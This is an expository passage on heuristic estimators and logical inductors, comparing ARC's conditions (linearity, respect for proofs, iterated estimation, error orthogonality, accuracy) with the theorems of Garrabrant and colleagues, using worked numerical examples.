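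A large circuit has too many cumulants to compute. An argument, in this method, is a list of the ones worth tracking, and the algorithm takes all the others to be 0. This is where it goes wrong. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The algorithm has found that X and Y have covariance 0.9, and so do Y and Z, but it is not tracking the covariance of X and Z. Someone asks for the average of

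(X − 2Y + Z)² = X² + 4Y² + Z² − 4XY − 4YZ + 2XZ.

The first three terms average 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, the next two average −3.6 each, and the algorithm estimates that the last averages 0. Its total estimate is therefore −1.2, although a square cannot be negative.

The third covariance cannot be 0, because two quantities so strongly correlated with Y must also be correlated with each other. Their covariance must be at least 0.62. Christiano and colleagues suggest 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the value in the maximum-entropy distribution, which is roughly the distribution that assumes least beyond the known covariances. The estimate for the square then becomes −1.2 + 2 × 0.81 = 0.42.

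One could instead replace any negative estimate of a square with 0, but they find this highly unsatisfying. It discards all the information behind the −1.2 and gives the smallest value a square can take. A simple version also breaks linearity, because the estimates of the six terms still add up to −1.2 rather than 0.

The maximum-entropy guess works for covariances with a moderate amount of computing time, but it doesn't work for higher cumulants. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, so X⁴ averages 103, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The third and fifth cumulants are 0, and the algorithm is not tracking the sixth. If it takes the sixth to be 0 too, it estimates X⁶ as 1515. Its estimate for the square (100X − X³)² = 10,000X² − 200X⁴ + X⁶ is then negative, at 10,000 − 20,600 + 1515 = −9085. (The paper gives −8485, apparently because it uses 100 as the average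 of X⁴.) The true average of X⁶ must be at least 103², or 10,609. No maximum-entropy distribution exists in this case, and Christiano and colleagues know of no general fix for higher cumulants that avoids an exponential slowdown.

### Solving for all the estimates at once

A possible remedy for both failures is to choose all the estimates together so that they satisfy every supplied proof. Eric Neyman, a co-author of both ARC papers, does this for boolean circuits in chapter 9 of the doctoral thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). A boolean circuit combines input bits by operations such as "and" and "or" and outputs a single bit. The goal is to estimate the acceptance probability p(C), the fraction of inputs for which circuit C outputs 1. Computing p(C) exactly by running C on every input would take about 10³⁰ runs for 100 input bits.

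In this setting, linearity requires the estimate for a circuit C to be the average of the estimates for C[x₁ = 0] and C[x₁ = 1], the circuits obtained by fixing C's first input bit at 0 and at 1. Respect for proofs requires the estimates to satisfy any proved linear inequality between acceptance probabilities. Even an exact copy of C counts as a different circuit, and its estimate may differ from C's until someone supplies a proof that the two acceptance probabilities are equal.

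Neyman has a reason for singling out linear inequalities. Suppose a proof shows that p(C) is either below 1/3 or above 2/3. Someone who doesn't know which may reasonably estimate 1/2, although 1/2 is certainly not the true value. Linear inequalities are different because they survive averaging: if one holds in every case that seems possible, it also holds for the averages over those cases. (So do other convex constraints, and the thesis extends the method to them with some caveats.)

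The algorithm has four steps.

1. It checks each argument and keeps the valid proofs of linear inequalities.
2. It adds the equations that come from fixing inputs, such as p(C[x₁ = 0]) + p(C[x₁ = 1]) = 2p(C).
3. It finds numbers that satisfy the whole list. This is a linear program, which known methods solve in polynomial time. There is always a solution, because the true probabilities satisfy everything on the list.
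4. It extends these numbers to the circuit in question, which may not appear in any proof. To do this, it gives a weight to each pattern of fixed inputs on the list, and models the circuit's output on any input as the sum of the weights of the patterns which that input fits. It chooses weights that reproduce the numbers from step 3, and returns the average of the model over the inputs that remain free.

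The estimates are linear because they are all averages of the same model. They respect the supplied proofs because the algorithm returns the number from step 3 for every circuit those proofs mention.

For example, let C output 1 exactly when both of its inputs are 1. Suppose someone proves that p(C) = 1/4 and that fixing either input at 1 raises the probability to 1/2. The algorithm gives a weight of −1/4 to the pattern with nothing fixed and 1/2 to each of the patterns x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.

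| x₁ | x₂ | Output of C | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |

The four estimates average 1/4, and the two rows with x₁ = 1 average 1/2, as the proofs require. The last estimate is negative, which is impossible for a probability, but nobody has supplied a proof about that input.

Such estimates can still be informative. Neyman generated 10,000 random formulas with ten variables and five clauses, where each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or", and the formula is true if all its clauses are. If one knows only the number of clauses, the best estimate of each formula's probability of being true is (7/8)⁵, about 51 per cent. For each variable, it is also easy to compute the average probability over all formulas that negate that variable in the same places as the given formula and are otherwise random.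 Adding the ten averages and subtracting nine times the overall average gives an estimate that explained 78 per cent of the variance in the true probabilities. (In the small example, the same method gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4.) Given proofs of these averages, the linear-programming estimator returns the same estimates.

The algorithm's weakness is in step 3. The list usually has many solutions, and the algorithm returns whichever one the solver finds. An extra inequality can change which solution that is, even if it adds no information about the circuit. Neyman considers using the centre of mass of all the solutions instead, which makes the choice definite, but shows that uninformative arguments change this estimate too.

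If nothing has been proved about three circuits except that their acceptance probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the centre-of-mass estimate for each is 1/2. Let C be the circuit that outputs 1 when all three do, and add the linear inequalities that relate p(C) to the other three probabilities, such as that p(C) cannot exceed any of them. The estimate for each of the original three then rises from 1/2 to 14/25, even though these inequalities hold for all circuits and so are no reason to revise anything.

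High values of the three probabilities pull the centre of mass upwards because they leave p(C) a wider range and so take up more of the solution space. If all three are 0.9, p(C) can lie anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, but if all three are 0.1, it can lie only between 0 and 0.1. Linearity and respect for proofs therefore do not guarantee sensible estimates, and ARC's condition on irrelevant arguments is also needed.

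### What the inductor's theorems guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues prove counterparts of linearity and respect for proofs for logical inductors, although a logical inductor has no list of constraints to solve. Their proofs use traders much like the one that buys a sentence and its negation.

"Logical Induction" first shows that the price of each sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 0.40 and 0.60, a trader could buy at the low point and sell at the high point forever. Limit coherence is the theorem that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. Every theorem has a limiting price of 1, every disprovable sentence has a limiting price of 0, and if φ and ψ cannot both be true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limiting prices. Haim Gaifman showed in a 1964 paper that such prices amount to a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of settling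 the questions the axioms leave open.

Limit coherence alone guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. Part of it is also fairly easy to achieve. A program that prices every sentence at 0 until it finds a proof, and at 1 from then on, gives provable and disprovable sentences the right prices in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues put more weight on theorems about how early the prices become reasonable.

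Their example is a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but whose running time grows rapidly with its input n. No single proof covers all inputs, but for each n, "the output on n is 0, 1 or 2" is a theorem, because running the program proves it. By provability induction, the theorem about quickly listed theorems from the previous section, the price of the n-th sentence on day n therefore approaches 1. Otherwise a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below 0.99, wait for the deductive process to confirm the sentence, and repeat. It would gain at least a cent each time and never have more than a dollar at risk.

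Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of them. But the theorem puts no bound on how long the inductor takes to reach that stage, and it guarantees nothing about any single sentence, such as the one for n = 7.

Which of the three outputs will occur may stay unpredictable for a long time, but exactly one must occur, so their prices should add up to 1. Affine coherence implies that the sum eventually stays close to 1. The theorem concerns a sequence A₁, A₂, A₃, … of linear combinations of sentences. A fast program can write down the sequence, and the coefficients stay within some bound. If every consistent world gives every Aₙ a value of at least b, then for any positive ε, the value of Aₙ at the prices of day n is eventually above b − ε. Likewise, if exactly three sentences in each of a series of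 groups of seven are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about 3, even if it is hard to tell which three are true.

This is the closest counterpart to respect for proofs, particularly in Neyman's version, since both concern linear inequalities. The inductor does not need to be given a proof of each inequality, but it may violate any of them by a wide margin on a particular day. For example, it might price each of the three outputs at 0.60 on day 1000, whereas an estimator that has the proof could never return those values.

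Garrabrant and colleagues define expectations for quantities other than truth values in terms of prices. If X lies between 0 and 1, its expectation on day n is the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", …, "X > (n − 1)/n". By their linearity theorem, if the axioms prove Zₙ = aₙXₙ + bₙYₙ for three sequences of such quantities, the difference between the expectation of Zₙ on day n and the same combination of the expectations of Xₙ and Yₙ shrinks to zero as n grows.

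On any one day, linearity can fail even if every price is perfect. Suppose that on day 10 the market prices all true sentences about 0.35 and 0.70 at 1 and all false ones at 0. Four of the ten sentences about 0.35 are true ("0.35 > 0" up to "0.35 > 0.3"), so its expectation is 0.40 rather than 0.35. Seven of the ten sentences about 0.70 are true, so its expectation is 0.70. Linearity requires the second expectation to be twice the first, which would be 0.80. Such rounding errors are at most 1/n on day n, but there is no known rate at which errors in the prices themselves shrink.

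Garrabrant and colleagues rejected a more familiar formula, which adds up the possible values of X weighted by their prices, because its results can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 until the market learns that X has only one value. The definition they chose keeps every expectation within its range but is linear only in the limit. The linear-programming estimator is exactly linear, but its estimates can fall outside the range, as the −1/4 in the example did.

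### Why full coherence cannot come at once

A better algorithm could not remove the need for a limit. Suppose a program could compute a coherent probability P for every sentence of arithmetic, with P = 1 for every theorem of Peano arithmetic. One could then use it to build a theory that proves or disproves every sentence of arithmetic.

List all the sentences as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and go through them in order, adding either φₖ or its negation to the theory. Let ψ be the conjunction of everything added so far, and suppose that P(ψ) is positive. Coherence requires

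P(ψ) = P(ψ and φₖ) + P(ψ and not φₖ),

so at least one of the two terms is positive. If the second is larger, add the negation of φₖ, and otherwise add φₖ. The new conjunction again has positive probability, and the process can continue. (If the program gives only approximations to P, one can compute both terms more and more precisely until one of them is clearly above 0.)

The resulting theory is complete because it contains every sentence or its negation. It includes all the theorems of Peano arithmetic because the negation of a theorem has probability 0, so the process never adds it. The theory is also consistent. A contradiction would follow from finitely many of the added sentences, so their conjunction would have probability 0, but the conjunction of the sentences added so far always has positive probability. A program can tell whether a sentence belongs to the theory by running the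 process until it adds the sentence or its negation.

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem (1931), as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser (1936), implies that a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic is incomplete if a program can list its axioms. So no computable probability assignment P is coherent and also assigns probability 1 to every theorem.

A logical inductor's prices each day are computable, so they cannot be fully coherent on any day, and the same is true of any other computable method. The inductor's limiting prices are coherent, so no program can compute them. A program can only produce prices that approach them.

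No program can take account of all the theorems at once, but the argument still allows coherence with a finite list of them. One could treat every sentence not built from others by "and", "or" and "not" as a fair coin, and discard the combinations of outcomes that conflict with the list. The remaining combinations give coherent probabilities, which a computer can calculate with truth tables, though very slowly.

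### Respecting only the supplied proofs

Heuristic estimators avoid this obstacle because they need to respect only the finitely many proofs in Π. With a fixed Π, the construction above fails. An estimator may well return 0 for the truth value of a theorem if Π does not contain its proof, and the process may then add the theorem's negation. Even splitting P(ψ) into two terms requires arguments that the split is valid for ψ and φₖ. The resulting sentences need not be consistent with arithmetic, so they don't conflict with Gödel and Rosser's theorem.

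Brute force can settle every question about boolean circuits, so the obstacle is running time, not computability. The linear-programming estimator avoids this obstacle in the same way. It runs in time polynomial in the length of its input, which includes the proofs, so the hard work of finding them has already been done by the people who supply them.

For this to work, a proof of a general statement must not count as a proof of all its instances. For example, a proof that no circuit has a negative acceptance probability places no constraint on the estimates, and each circuit needs a separate argument. In the two-input example, a single argument about the input (0, 0) would remove the negative estimate. A circuit with 100 inputs would need up to 2¹⁰⁰ such arguments.

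A natural additional rule would require estimates to lie between 0 and 1. Neyman proves that no polynomial-time estimator can satisfy this rule together with linearity and respect for proofs, unless P = PP. P = PP would mean that computers can quickly count the solutions of hard logical puzzles, and it would also imply P = NP.

The proof uses formulas like the 10,000 random ones in the experiment. It treats the choice of which variables to negate as extra inputs, so that one large circuit contains all the formulas with a given arrangement of variables. With k clauses, this circuit outputs 1 on exactly (7/8)ᵏ of its inputs, which has a short proof. Each clause has eight possible placements of negations, and for each placement there is a short proof that the output is always 0 when the variables make the clause false. For five clauses, this comes to 41 facts in all.

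Now suppose every estimate lies between 0 and 1. If nonnegative estimates average 0, each of them must be 0, so the estimator returns 0 on every input that makes some clause false. On the remaining inputs it returns at most 1. The overall average must equal (7/8)ᵏ, the fraction of inputs on which the circuit outputs 1, so the estimator must return exactly 1 on each of those inputs. Its estimates therefore match the circuit everywhere, and by linearity its estimate for each individual formula is exact. Multiplying that estimate by the number of possible inputs gives the number of solutions.

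This seemingly sensible rule would thus let us solve a very hard problem from a few dozen easy facts. A fast, linear estimator that respects proofs must therefore return some impossible probabilities, at least until someone supplies arguments that rule them out.

The same restriction applies to the program that outputs 0, 1 or 2. An estimator's values for the three possible outputs on input n must add up to 1 only if Π contains a proof for that n, and the only known proof may consist of running the program. A logical inductor's prices eventually add up to nearly 1 without such a proof, but nobody can say in advance how large n must be.

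## Estimating one's own later estimates

Linearity and respect for proofs constrain an estimator's guesses about digits, circuits and primes. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues added conditions on its guesses about its own guesses. They express the principle of unpredictable errors in formulas modeled on two laws of probability theory. Garrabrant and colleagues derive similar results for logical inductors from the logical induction criterion.

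### Two laws of probability theory

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a patient has an infection, and orders a test. The test has a 20 per cent chance of coming back positive, which would raise the doctor's estimate to 90 per cent. A negative result must then lower it to 15 per cent, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3. If the doctor planned to say 40 per cent after a negative result, the later estimate would average 50 per cent, and the doctor would have no reason to wait for the test before moving to 50.

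The doctor can predict that the estimate will probably fall, since a negative result is four times as likely as a positive one. But the likely small fall and the unlikely large rise cancel out, so the expected change is zero, which probability theorists call the martingale property. In this sense, a Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability, cannot predict the direction of their next update.

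The general rule is the law of iterated expectations. If H is some information and H′ is part of it, then

E[E[Y | H] | H′] = E[Y | H′].

Someone who has only H′, and who estimates what they would say if they had all of H, arrives at their present estimate.

A stronger law concerns errors. It has no standard name, and Christiano and colleagues call it the projection law. For any other random quantity X,

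E[(Y − E[Y | H]) · E[X | H] | H′] = 0.

For example, someone rolls a die and announces only whether the result is even. The best estimate is 4 after "even" (the average of 2, 4 and 6) and 3 after "odd". Either way the error is −2, 0 or 2 with equal chances, so it averages 0. Multiplying the error by any number that depends only on the announcement leaves its average at 0. Someone who ignored the announcement and always estimated 3.5 would be too low by 0.5 on average after "even" and too high by 0.5 after "odd", so anyone who heard the announcement could predict the average error.

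The name comes from a geometric picture. One can treat random quantities as vectors, with two of them perpendicular if their product averages 0. The best estimate of Y is then the quantity closest to Y among all those that H determines. The error is the vector from that estimate to Y, and it is perpendicular to every quantity that H determines.

### Iterated estimation

The estimator's version of the first law is iterated estimation:

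G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π′ ⊆ Π.

Let Y again be the sum of the twenty square-root digits, and let π₁₀₁ and π₁₀₂ be the proofs of the digits of √101 and √102. An estimator with only π₁₀₁ returns 90.5 for Y. If it also had π₁₀₂, it would return 5 + d + 18 × 4.5 = 86 + d, where d is the digit of √102. Without π₁₀₂, it treats all ten values of d as equally likely, so its estimate of 86 + d is 90.5, as the condition requires.

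The analogy with the doctor is imperfect because the doctor cannot see tomorrow's test result, whereas the expression G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) contains the whole text of π₁₀₂. An estimator could read there that the digit is 4 and return 90. Christiano and colleagues don't want this, because merging arguments is hard in general. They want an estimator to take account only of the arguments it receives as arguments. The later estimate is unpredictable because the estimator has not done the work needed to find it, even though it has all the information.

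Iterated estimation is awkward for confident estimates. Suppose an estimator keeps its estimates of truth values between 0 and 1, and returns 1 for some conjecture. It must then also return 1 for its later estimate of the conjecture, whatever further arguments that estimate would use. The estimator therefore cannot allow for a downward revision, since even a 1 per cent chance of dropping to 0 would lower the expected later estimate to 0.99. Yet such revisions happen. For example, the presumption of independence at first gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime.

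Christiano and colleagues (2022) accept that these probabilities measure only the uncertainty due to chance and leave out the possibility of revision. They also consider an estimator that allows for structure nobody has noticed yet. This could avoid the overconfidence, but the estimator might have to go on forever allowing for a counterargument that doesn't exist.

### Error orthogonality

The estimator's version of the projection law is error orthogonality:

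G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0 whenever Π₁ ⊆ Π and Π₂ ⊆ Π.

There are three sets of arguments here. The estimate of Y whose error is being considered comes from Π, the multiplier comes from Π₁, and the outer estimator uses Π₂ to estimate the product. Christiano and colleagues work through four cases, with Y as the sum of the digits and X as the digit of √101.

| Π | Π₁ | Π₂ | Estimate of the product |
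|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | 0 |
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | none | 0 |
| none | none | π₁₀₁ | 2.25 |
| none | π₁₀₁ | none | 8.25 |

If all three sets contain π₁₀₁, the outer estimator uses 5 as the multiplier. It estimates Y as 90.5, which is also the inner estimate, so its estimate of the error is 0 and it returns 5 × 0 = 0.

The expected error is still 0 if the outer estimator isn't given π₁₀₁, because it is 0 for every possible value d of that digit. The inner estimate would be d + 85.5, which is also the best guess of Y given d.

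The condition does not apply to the other two cases, because in each of them one of the smaller sets contains an argument that Π lacks. When only the outer estimator has π₁₀₁, its estimate of Y is 90.5. It also has access to the inner estimates, which are 90 for Y and 4.5 for X, so it returns (90.5 − 90) × 4.5 = 2.25. This is not a flaw, because new information can often reveal an error in an earlier estimate.

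When only the multiplier uses π₁₀₁, the inner estimate of Y is 90 whatever the digit d is. A high digit makes the multiplier large and also makes Y likely to exceed 90, so the two are positively correlated. Christiano and colleagues say only that the estimate of the product is positive. If the ten digits are equally likely, it equals the variance of the digit, which is 8.25. Because this value is positive, the estimate of Y could be improved. Adding d − 4.5 to the estimate of Y would remove the correlation, and an estimator that has π₁₀₁ makes this adjustment.

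### Pulling out known factors

If X is always 1, the projection law reduces to the law of iterated expectations. Error orthogonality does not reduce to iterated estimation in the same way, because the multiplier G(1 | Π₁) appears in the expression as a program that outputs 1. Its value is 1, since an estimator must get constants right, but linearity only allows one to factor out a number, such as the 5 in 5Y, and not a program that outputs 5. Christiano and colleagues therefore note that one may also need to assume that G(Z · G(1 | Π₁) | Π₂) = G(Z | Π₂) for every expression Z.

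This is a special case of pulling out known factors. In probability theory, if H settles the value of W, then E[WZ | H] = W · E[Z | H]. The natural counterpart for an estimator is

G(G(X | Π) · Z | Π) = G(X | Π) · G(Z | Π).

Linearity and respect for proofs guarantee this only if Π contains a proof about the particular product, for example that G(X | Π) · Z = 5Z.

In probability theory, the projection law follows from pulling out known factors and the law of iterated expectations. Given H, the multiplier is known and the error has expectation 0, so their product also has expectation 0. Taking the expectation of this 0 given H′ yields 0 again. For an estimator, this last step can fail. Its estimate of the product given Π may be 0, but its estimate given only Π₂ may not reflect this. Error orthogonality therefore remains a separate condition.

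### Special cases and the estimator's own code

An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation trivially. For example, the midpoint estimator returns 1/2 for the product AB, where 1/4 would be sensible. Suppose it is given an extra rule so that, when the expression has the form G(Y | Π) and the available arguments Π′ are part of Π, it returns G(Y | Π′). The new estimator satisfies iterated estimation but still returns 1/2 for AB.

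Christiano and colleagues want the condition to follow from the estimator's general behaviour, and compare it to a fact about proof verifiers. For any verifier V, the statement "if V accepts π as a proof of x, then x" always has a proof. If V accepts π, then π itself proves x. If V rejects π, a record of V's run shows this, and the statement is trivially true. A verifier could recognise statements of this form and accept them at once, but a well-designed one checks their proofs like any others.

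Christiano and colleagues leave open whether special-casing can always patch an estimator that is linear and respects proofs. Linearity requires the estimator to give matching answers for expressions such as 2 · G(Y | Π) + Z, and respect for proofs requires it to respond correctly to proofs about its own output. If such a patch is always possible, the new conditions add nothing to the old ones.

The two conditions are also hard to use in a search for an estimator. Linearity has consequences for simple inputs. For example, the estimate of 2Y must be twice the estimate of Y. But every instance of iterated estimation or error orthogonality includes the estimator's own program in the expression, so someone who has not yet written the program cannot work out what the instance requires.

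These problems led Christiano and colleagues to try replacing the principle with accuracy over a distribution. After rejecting that too, the Alignment Research Center wrote in October 2024 that it had found no satisfying way to formalize the principle. It hoped that a good version, combined with linearity and respect for proofs, would force an estimator to behave reasonably.

### What a logical inductor expects of its later prices

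A logical inductor can also assign probabilities to claims about its own prices. A program computes these prices, so a claim such as "the price of φ on day 2000 is above 0.70" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic and priced like any other.

Let Y₁, Y₂, Y₃, … be quantities between 0 and 1 that a fast program can write down. For each day n, let m be some later day chosen by a fixed rule, such as m = 2n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

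Eₙ(Yₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Yₙ)),

where Eₙ is the expectation on day n and ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. They call this theorem expected future expectations. The version for probabilities is no expected net update: the price of φₙ on day n is approximately the price that the market expects it to have on day m. A similar theorem covers a market's expectation of its own expectation on the same day, which corresponds to iterated estimation with Π′ = Π.

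A market that violated this would lose money to a simple trade. Suppose that on infinitely many days the market's price for φₙ is 0.40 but its expected price for day m is 0.60. A trader buys a share of φₙ for 0.40 dollars and sells, for 0.60 dollars, a claim that pays the price on day m. The claim is a bundle of shares in sentences such as "the price on day m is above 0.3", and its value matches the price to within 1/n. If the price on day m is p, the trader sells its share for p dollars and owes p dollars on the claim. It keeps the 0.20 dollars whatever p is, and whether or not φₙ is true. Like earlier traders, it waits for each claim to settle before trading again, so its possible losses stay bounded.

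### The version with weights

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a version in which a weight multiplies both sides:

Eₙ(Yₙ · wₘ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Yₙ) · wₘ).

The weight wₘ is a number between 0 and 1, given by a continuous formula in the prices up to day m. Moving everything to one side gives the expected product of the error Yₙ − Eₘ(Yₙ) and the weight wₘ, which must approach zero. This condition is close to error orthogonality, and the parts correspond as follows.

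| Error orthogonality | Theorem with weights |
|---|---|
| the quantity Y | the quantity Yₙ |
| the inner estimate G(Y \| Π) | the later expectation Eₘ(Yₙ) |
| the multiplier G(X \| Π₁) | the weight wₘ |
| Π₁ ⊆ Π | the weight uses no prices after day m |
| the outer estimator, with Π₂ | the expectation on day n |
| Π₂ ⊆ Π | day n comes before day m |
| exactly 0 | approaches 0 as n grows |

The cases where the digit example gave 2.25 and 8.25 also have counterparts. An expectation formed after day m, or a weight that uses later prices, may reveal an error in the expectation of day m.

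The trade from the previous example still works with weights. On day n, the trader buys a claim worth Yₙ · wₘ and sells one worth Eₘ(Yₙ) · wₘ. On day m, the weight is a known number, so the trader sells wₘ shares of Yₙ to cancel what it holds and uses the proceeds to cover what it owes. The weights are restricted because the trader's order on day m depends on wₘ, so wₘ has to obey the rules for traders' orders.

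### Self-trust

One application of weights is a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call self-trust. Very roughly, a logical inductor's probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above p, is at least p. For example, suppose the inductor gives φ a probability of 0.10 today, and gives a 5 per cent chance that φ's probability will be above 0.95 on day m. Then at least 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 of today's 0.10 must come from that case. The inductor's later confidence counts as evidence for φ, even though φ's current probability is low.

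The result follows from the theorem with weights, using a weight that is 0 when the price of φₙ on day m is at most p and rises steeply but continuously to 1 just above p. The price on day m is above p wherever this weight is positive, so the expected product of that price and the weight is at least p times the expected weight. By the theorem, the expected product of φₙ's truth value and the weight is approximately the same, so it is also at least about p times the expected weight.

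The theorem would be false if the weight jumped from 0 to 1. Let φₙ be true exactly when its own price on day m is below 0.50. A price of 0.50 or more then makes φₙ false, so the market comes to assign almost no probability to "φₙ is true and its price on day m is at least 0.50". But the price on day m will be extremely close to 0.50, and the market today gives it about an equal chance of landing on either side. Self-trust with a jump at 0.50 would therefore require the probability of the quoted statement to be at least 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25.

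With a continuous weight, the contradiction disappears. The inductor gives φₙ a probability of about 0.50 if one supposes that the later price is very close to 0.50, but a probability near 0 if one supposes that the price is exactly 0.50. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this an advantage because a good reasoner should generally trust its later beliefs but still recognize when a paradox will make them unreliable.

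### Exact conditions and limiting theorems

As with linearity, ARC's conditions are exact, while the inductor's theorems hold only in the limit. A logical inductor may therefore price φ at 0.40 on day 1000 even though its expected price for the next day is 0.60.

Estimators and inductors also differ in what separates an earlier belief from a later one. An estimator is given additional arguments, which can be any set, including a biased selection, whereas an inductor's beliefs are separated by the passage of time. By day m the deductive process has published more theorems, the traders have longer records, and nobody has chosen which considerations will affect the market. The theorems about inductors therefore don't cover the effect of a single new argument, which is the case that interests ARC.

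Iterated estimation is a separate condition on heuristic estimators, whereas the inductor's theorems follow from the logical induction criterion. This difference matters for the special-casing objection, because adding a rule for sentences about its own prices cannot turn a bad market into a logical inductor. Traders can still exploit its other prices. An inductor's expectations about itself come from the same process as all its other prices, which is what Christiano and colleagues want for an estimator. But that process learns from a record of successes and failures, so its success is only weak evidence that an estimator without such a record could meet the exact conditions.

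Error orthogonality allows a much wider range of multipliers. The multiplier can be the estimate of any expression X from any part of Π. For example, X could be 1 if some estimate is at least 0.50 and 0 otherwise, which is the kind of jump that an inductor's weights must not have. Self-referential sentences can cause problems for an estimator here as well.

### Hearing that a persuasive argument exists

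Self-trust concerns one definite later belief, the price on day m. For an estimator, the nearest equivalent is its estimate from a definite set of arguments. Let φ stand for a truth value, and suppose that Π′ contains a proof that G(φ | Π) = 0.95, where Π is a larger set. By linearity and respect for proofs, the estimator with Π′ must return 0.95 for G(φ | Π). By iterated estimation, it must then also return 0.95 for φ. It accepts the verdict of the larger set without having worked through the other arguments in it. (Since Π contains Π′, the proof has to describe a set that includes the proof itself, which requires a self-referential construction.)

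The situation is different if the estimator learns only that some persuasive argument exists. Persuasive arguments exist for many false conclusions, because someone can select which true facts to present. For example, nine of the twenty square-root digits are 5 or higher, and they add up to 60. If the estimator sees proofs of only those nine digits, its estimate of Y rises to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, although the true sum is 78.

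In fact, someone who has computed none of the digits should expect the most favourable selection to give an even higher estimate. The larger of a random digit and 4.5 averages 5.75, so the expected estimate is 20 × 5.75 = 115. Learning that the most favourable selection reaches only 109.5 is therefore a reason to lower one's estimate of Y.

Christiano and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that how far to move after seeing a persuasive argument depends on how somebody chose it, and that an estimator that makes no assumptions about the choice cannot take this into account. Trusting an unseen argument is reasonable only with some information about its source. A logical inductor has such information about its later prices because it has access to the program that will produce them.

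Selection does not matter for formal proofs, since a valid proof settles the question whoever chose it. The obstacle for formal proofs is Löb's theorem, published by Martin Löb in 1955. If a theory that includes basic arithmetic proves "if φ has a proof, then φ", then it already proves φ. So the theory cannot derive φ from the fact that a proof of φ exists, unless it could derive φ anyway. For any particular text π, the theory can prove "if π is a proof of φ, then φ", as in the example of the verifier V, but it generally cannot prove this for all texts at once.

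The same obstacle need not apply to an estimator, because Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove, and trust requires only a high estimate. An estimator that is told φ has a proof could return 0.99 for φ without a proof that the axioms are reliable. It could not do this for every φ, because once it is given a proof that 0 ≠ 1, it must return 0 for "0 = 1", even if it is also told that someone has derived "0 = 1" from the axioms.

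The proof of Löb's theorem also depends on combining proofs without losing certainty. A proof of A and a proof of "if A, then B" together make a proof of B. With merely persuasive arguments, probabilities of 0.95 for both A and "if A, then B" guarantee only that B has probability at least 0.90, and either argument might undermine the other.

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues were similarly hopeful about a related property they call soundness. An estimator is sound if no set of arguments can push its estimate of a true sentence towards 0 in a way that further arguments can never reverse. They know of no self-referential sentence that rules out soundness, but one does rule out the stronger property that further arguments can always bring the estimate of a true sentence back towards 1.

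The self-trust theorem holds for logical inductors over Peano arithmetic, a theory to which Löb's theorem applies. A system can therefore come to trust its own later beliefs without proving that they are correct, at least in the limit and with continuous weights.

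## Accuracy on average, over a distribution and over time

Accuracy is the alternative that Christiano and colleagues tried and rejected. It concerns an estimator's actual average error over many expressions of the same kind, rather than the error the estimator expects, and its definition does not refer to the estimator's own program. Logical inductors have a similar property when errors are averaged over days. Recent online forecasting algorithms achieve this property quickly, provided that the forecaster learns the right answer after each forecast.

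### Accuracy with respect to a predictor

Let D be a probability distribution over expressions, such as matrices with random entries. An estimator f returns a number f(Y) for each expression Y, and a predictor X is any other number that one can compute from the expression. The estimator is X-accurate over D if

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0,

where E is the average over D. Ordinary probability theory applies here because chance now decides which expression comes up, even though each expression has a fixed value.

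If X is always 1, the condition means that the estimator is right on average. An estimator is self-accurate if its error is uncorrelated in this sense with its own output, which is the case X = f(Y). It is multiaccurate for a set of predictors if it is X-accurate for every X in the set. The term "multiaccurate" comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where it describes predictions that pass a given collection of statistical tests for bias.

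For example, let Y be 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Estimator | 1-accurate | c₁-accurate | Self-accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3c₂ | yes | no | yes |
| 2c₁ | yes | yes | yes |
| 2c₁ + c₂ | yes | yes | no |
| 2c₁ + 3c₂ + 1 | no | yes | no |

The estimator 2c₁ passes all three tests although it ignores c₂. The last estimator is never off by more than 1 but fails two of the tests. Accuracy therefore means that the listed predictors contain nothing that would help correct the estimate by simple addition, not that the errors are small.

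To see why, suppose one adds cX to the estimate, for some constant c. The average squared error becomes

E[(Y − f)²] − 2c · E[(Y − f)X] + c² · E[X²],

which is smallest when c = E[(Y − f)X] / E[X²]. If f is X-accurate, this best c is 0, and adding any multiple of X makes the estimate worse or leaves it unchanged. For the estimator 3c₂ and the predictor c₁, the best c is 2, and adding 2c₁ gives exactly Y. In the same way, nobody can improve a self-accurate estimator by multiplying it by a constant. The estimator 2c₁ + c₂ is not self-accurate, and multiplying it by 1.4 lowers its average squared error from 4 to 3.2.

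Linear regression produces accurate estimators. Given predictors X₁, …, Xₘ, it gives the combination β₁X₁ + … + βₘXₘ with the smallest average squared error. Adding a multiple of any predictor cannot reduce this error, so the combination is accurate for all of them. It is also self-accurate, because it is a combination of the predictors.

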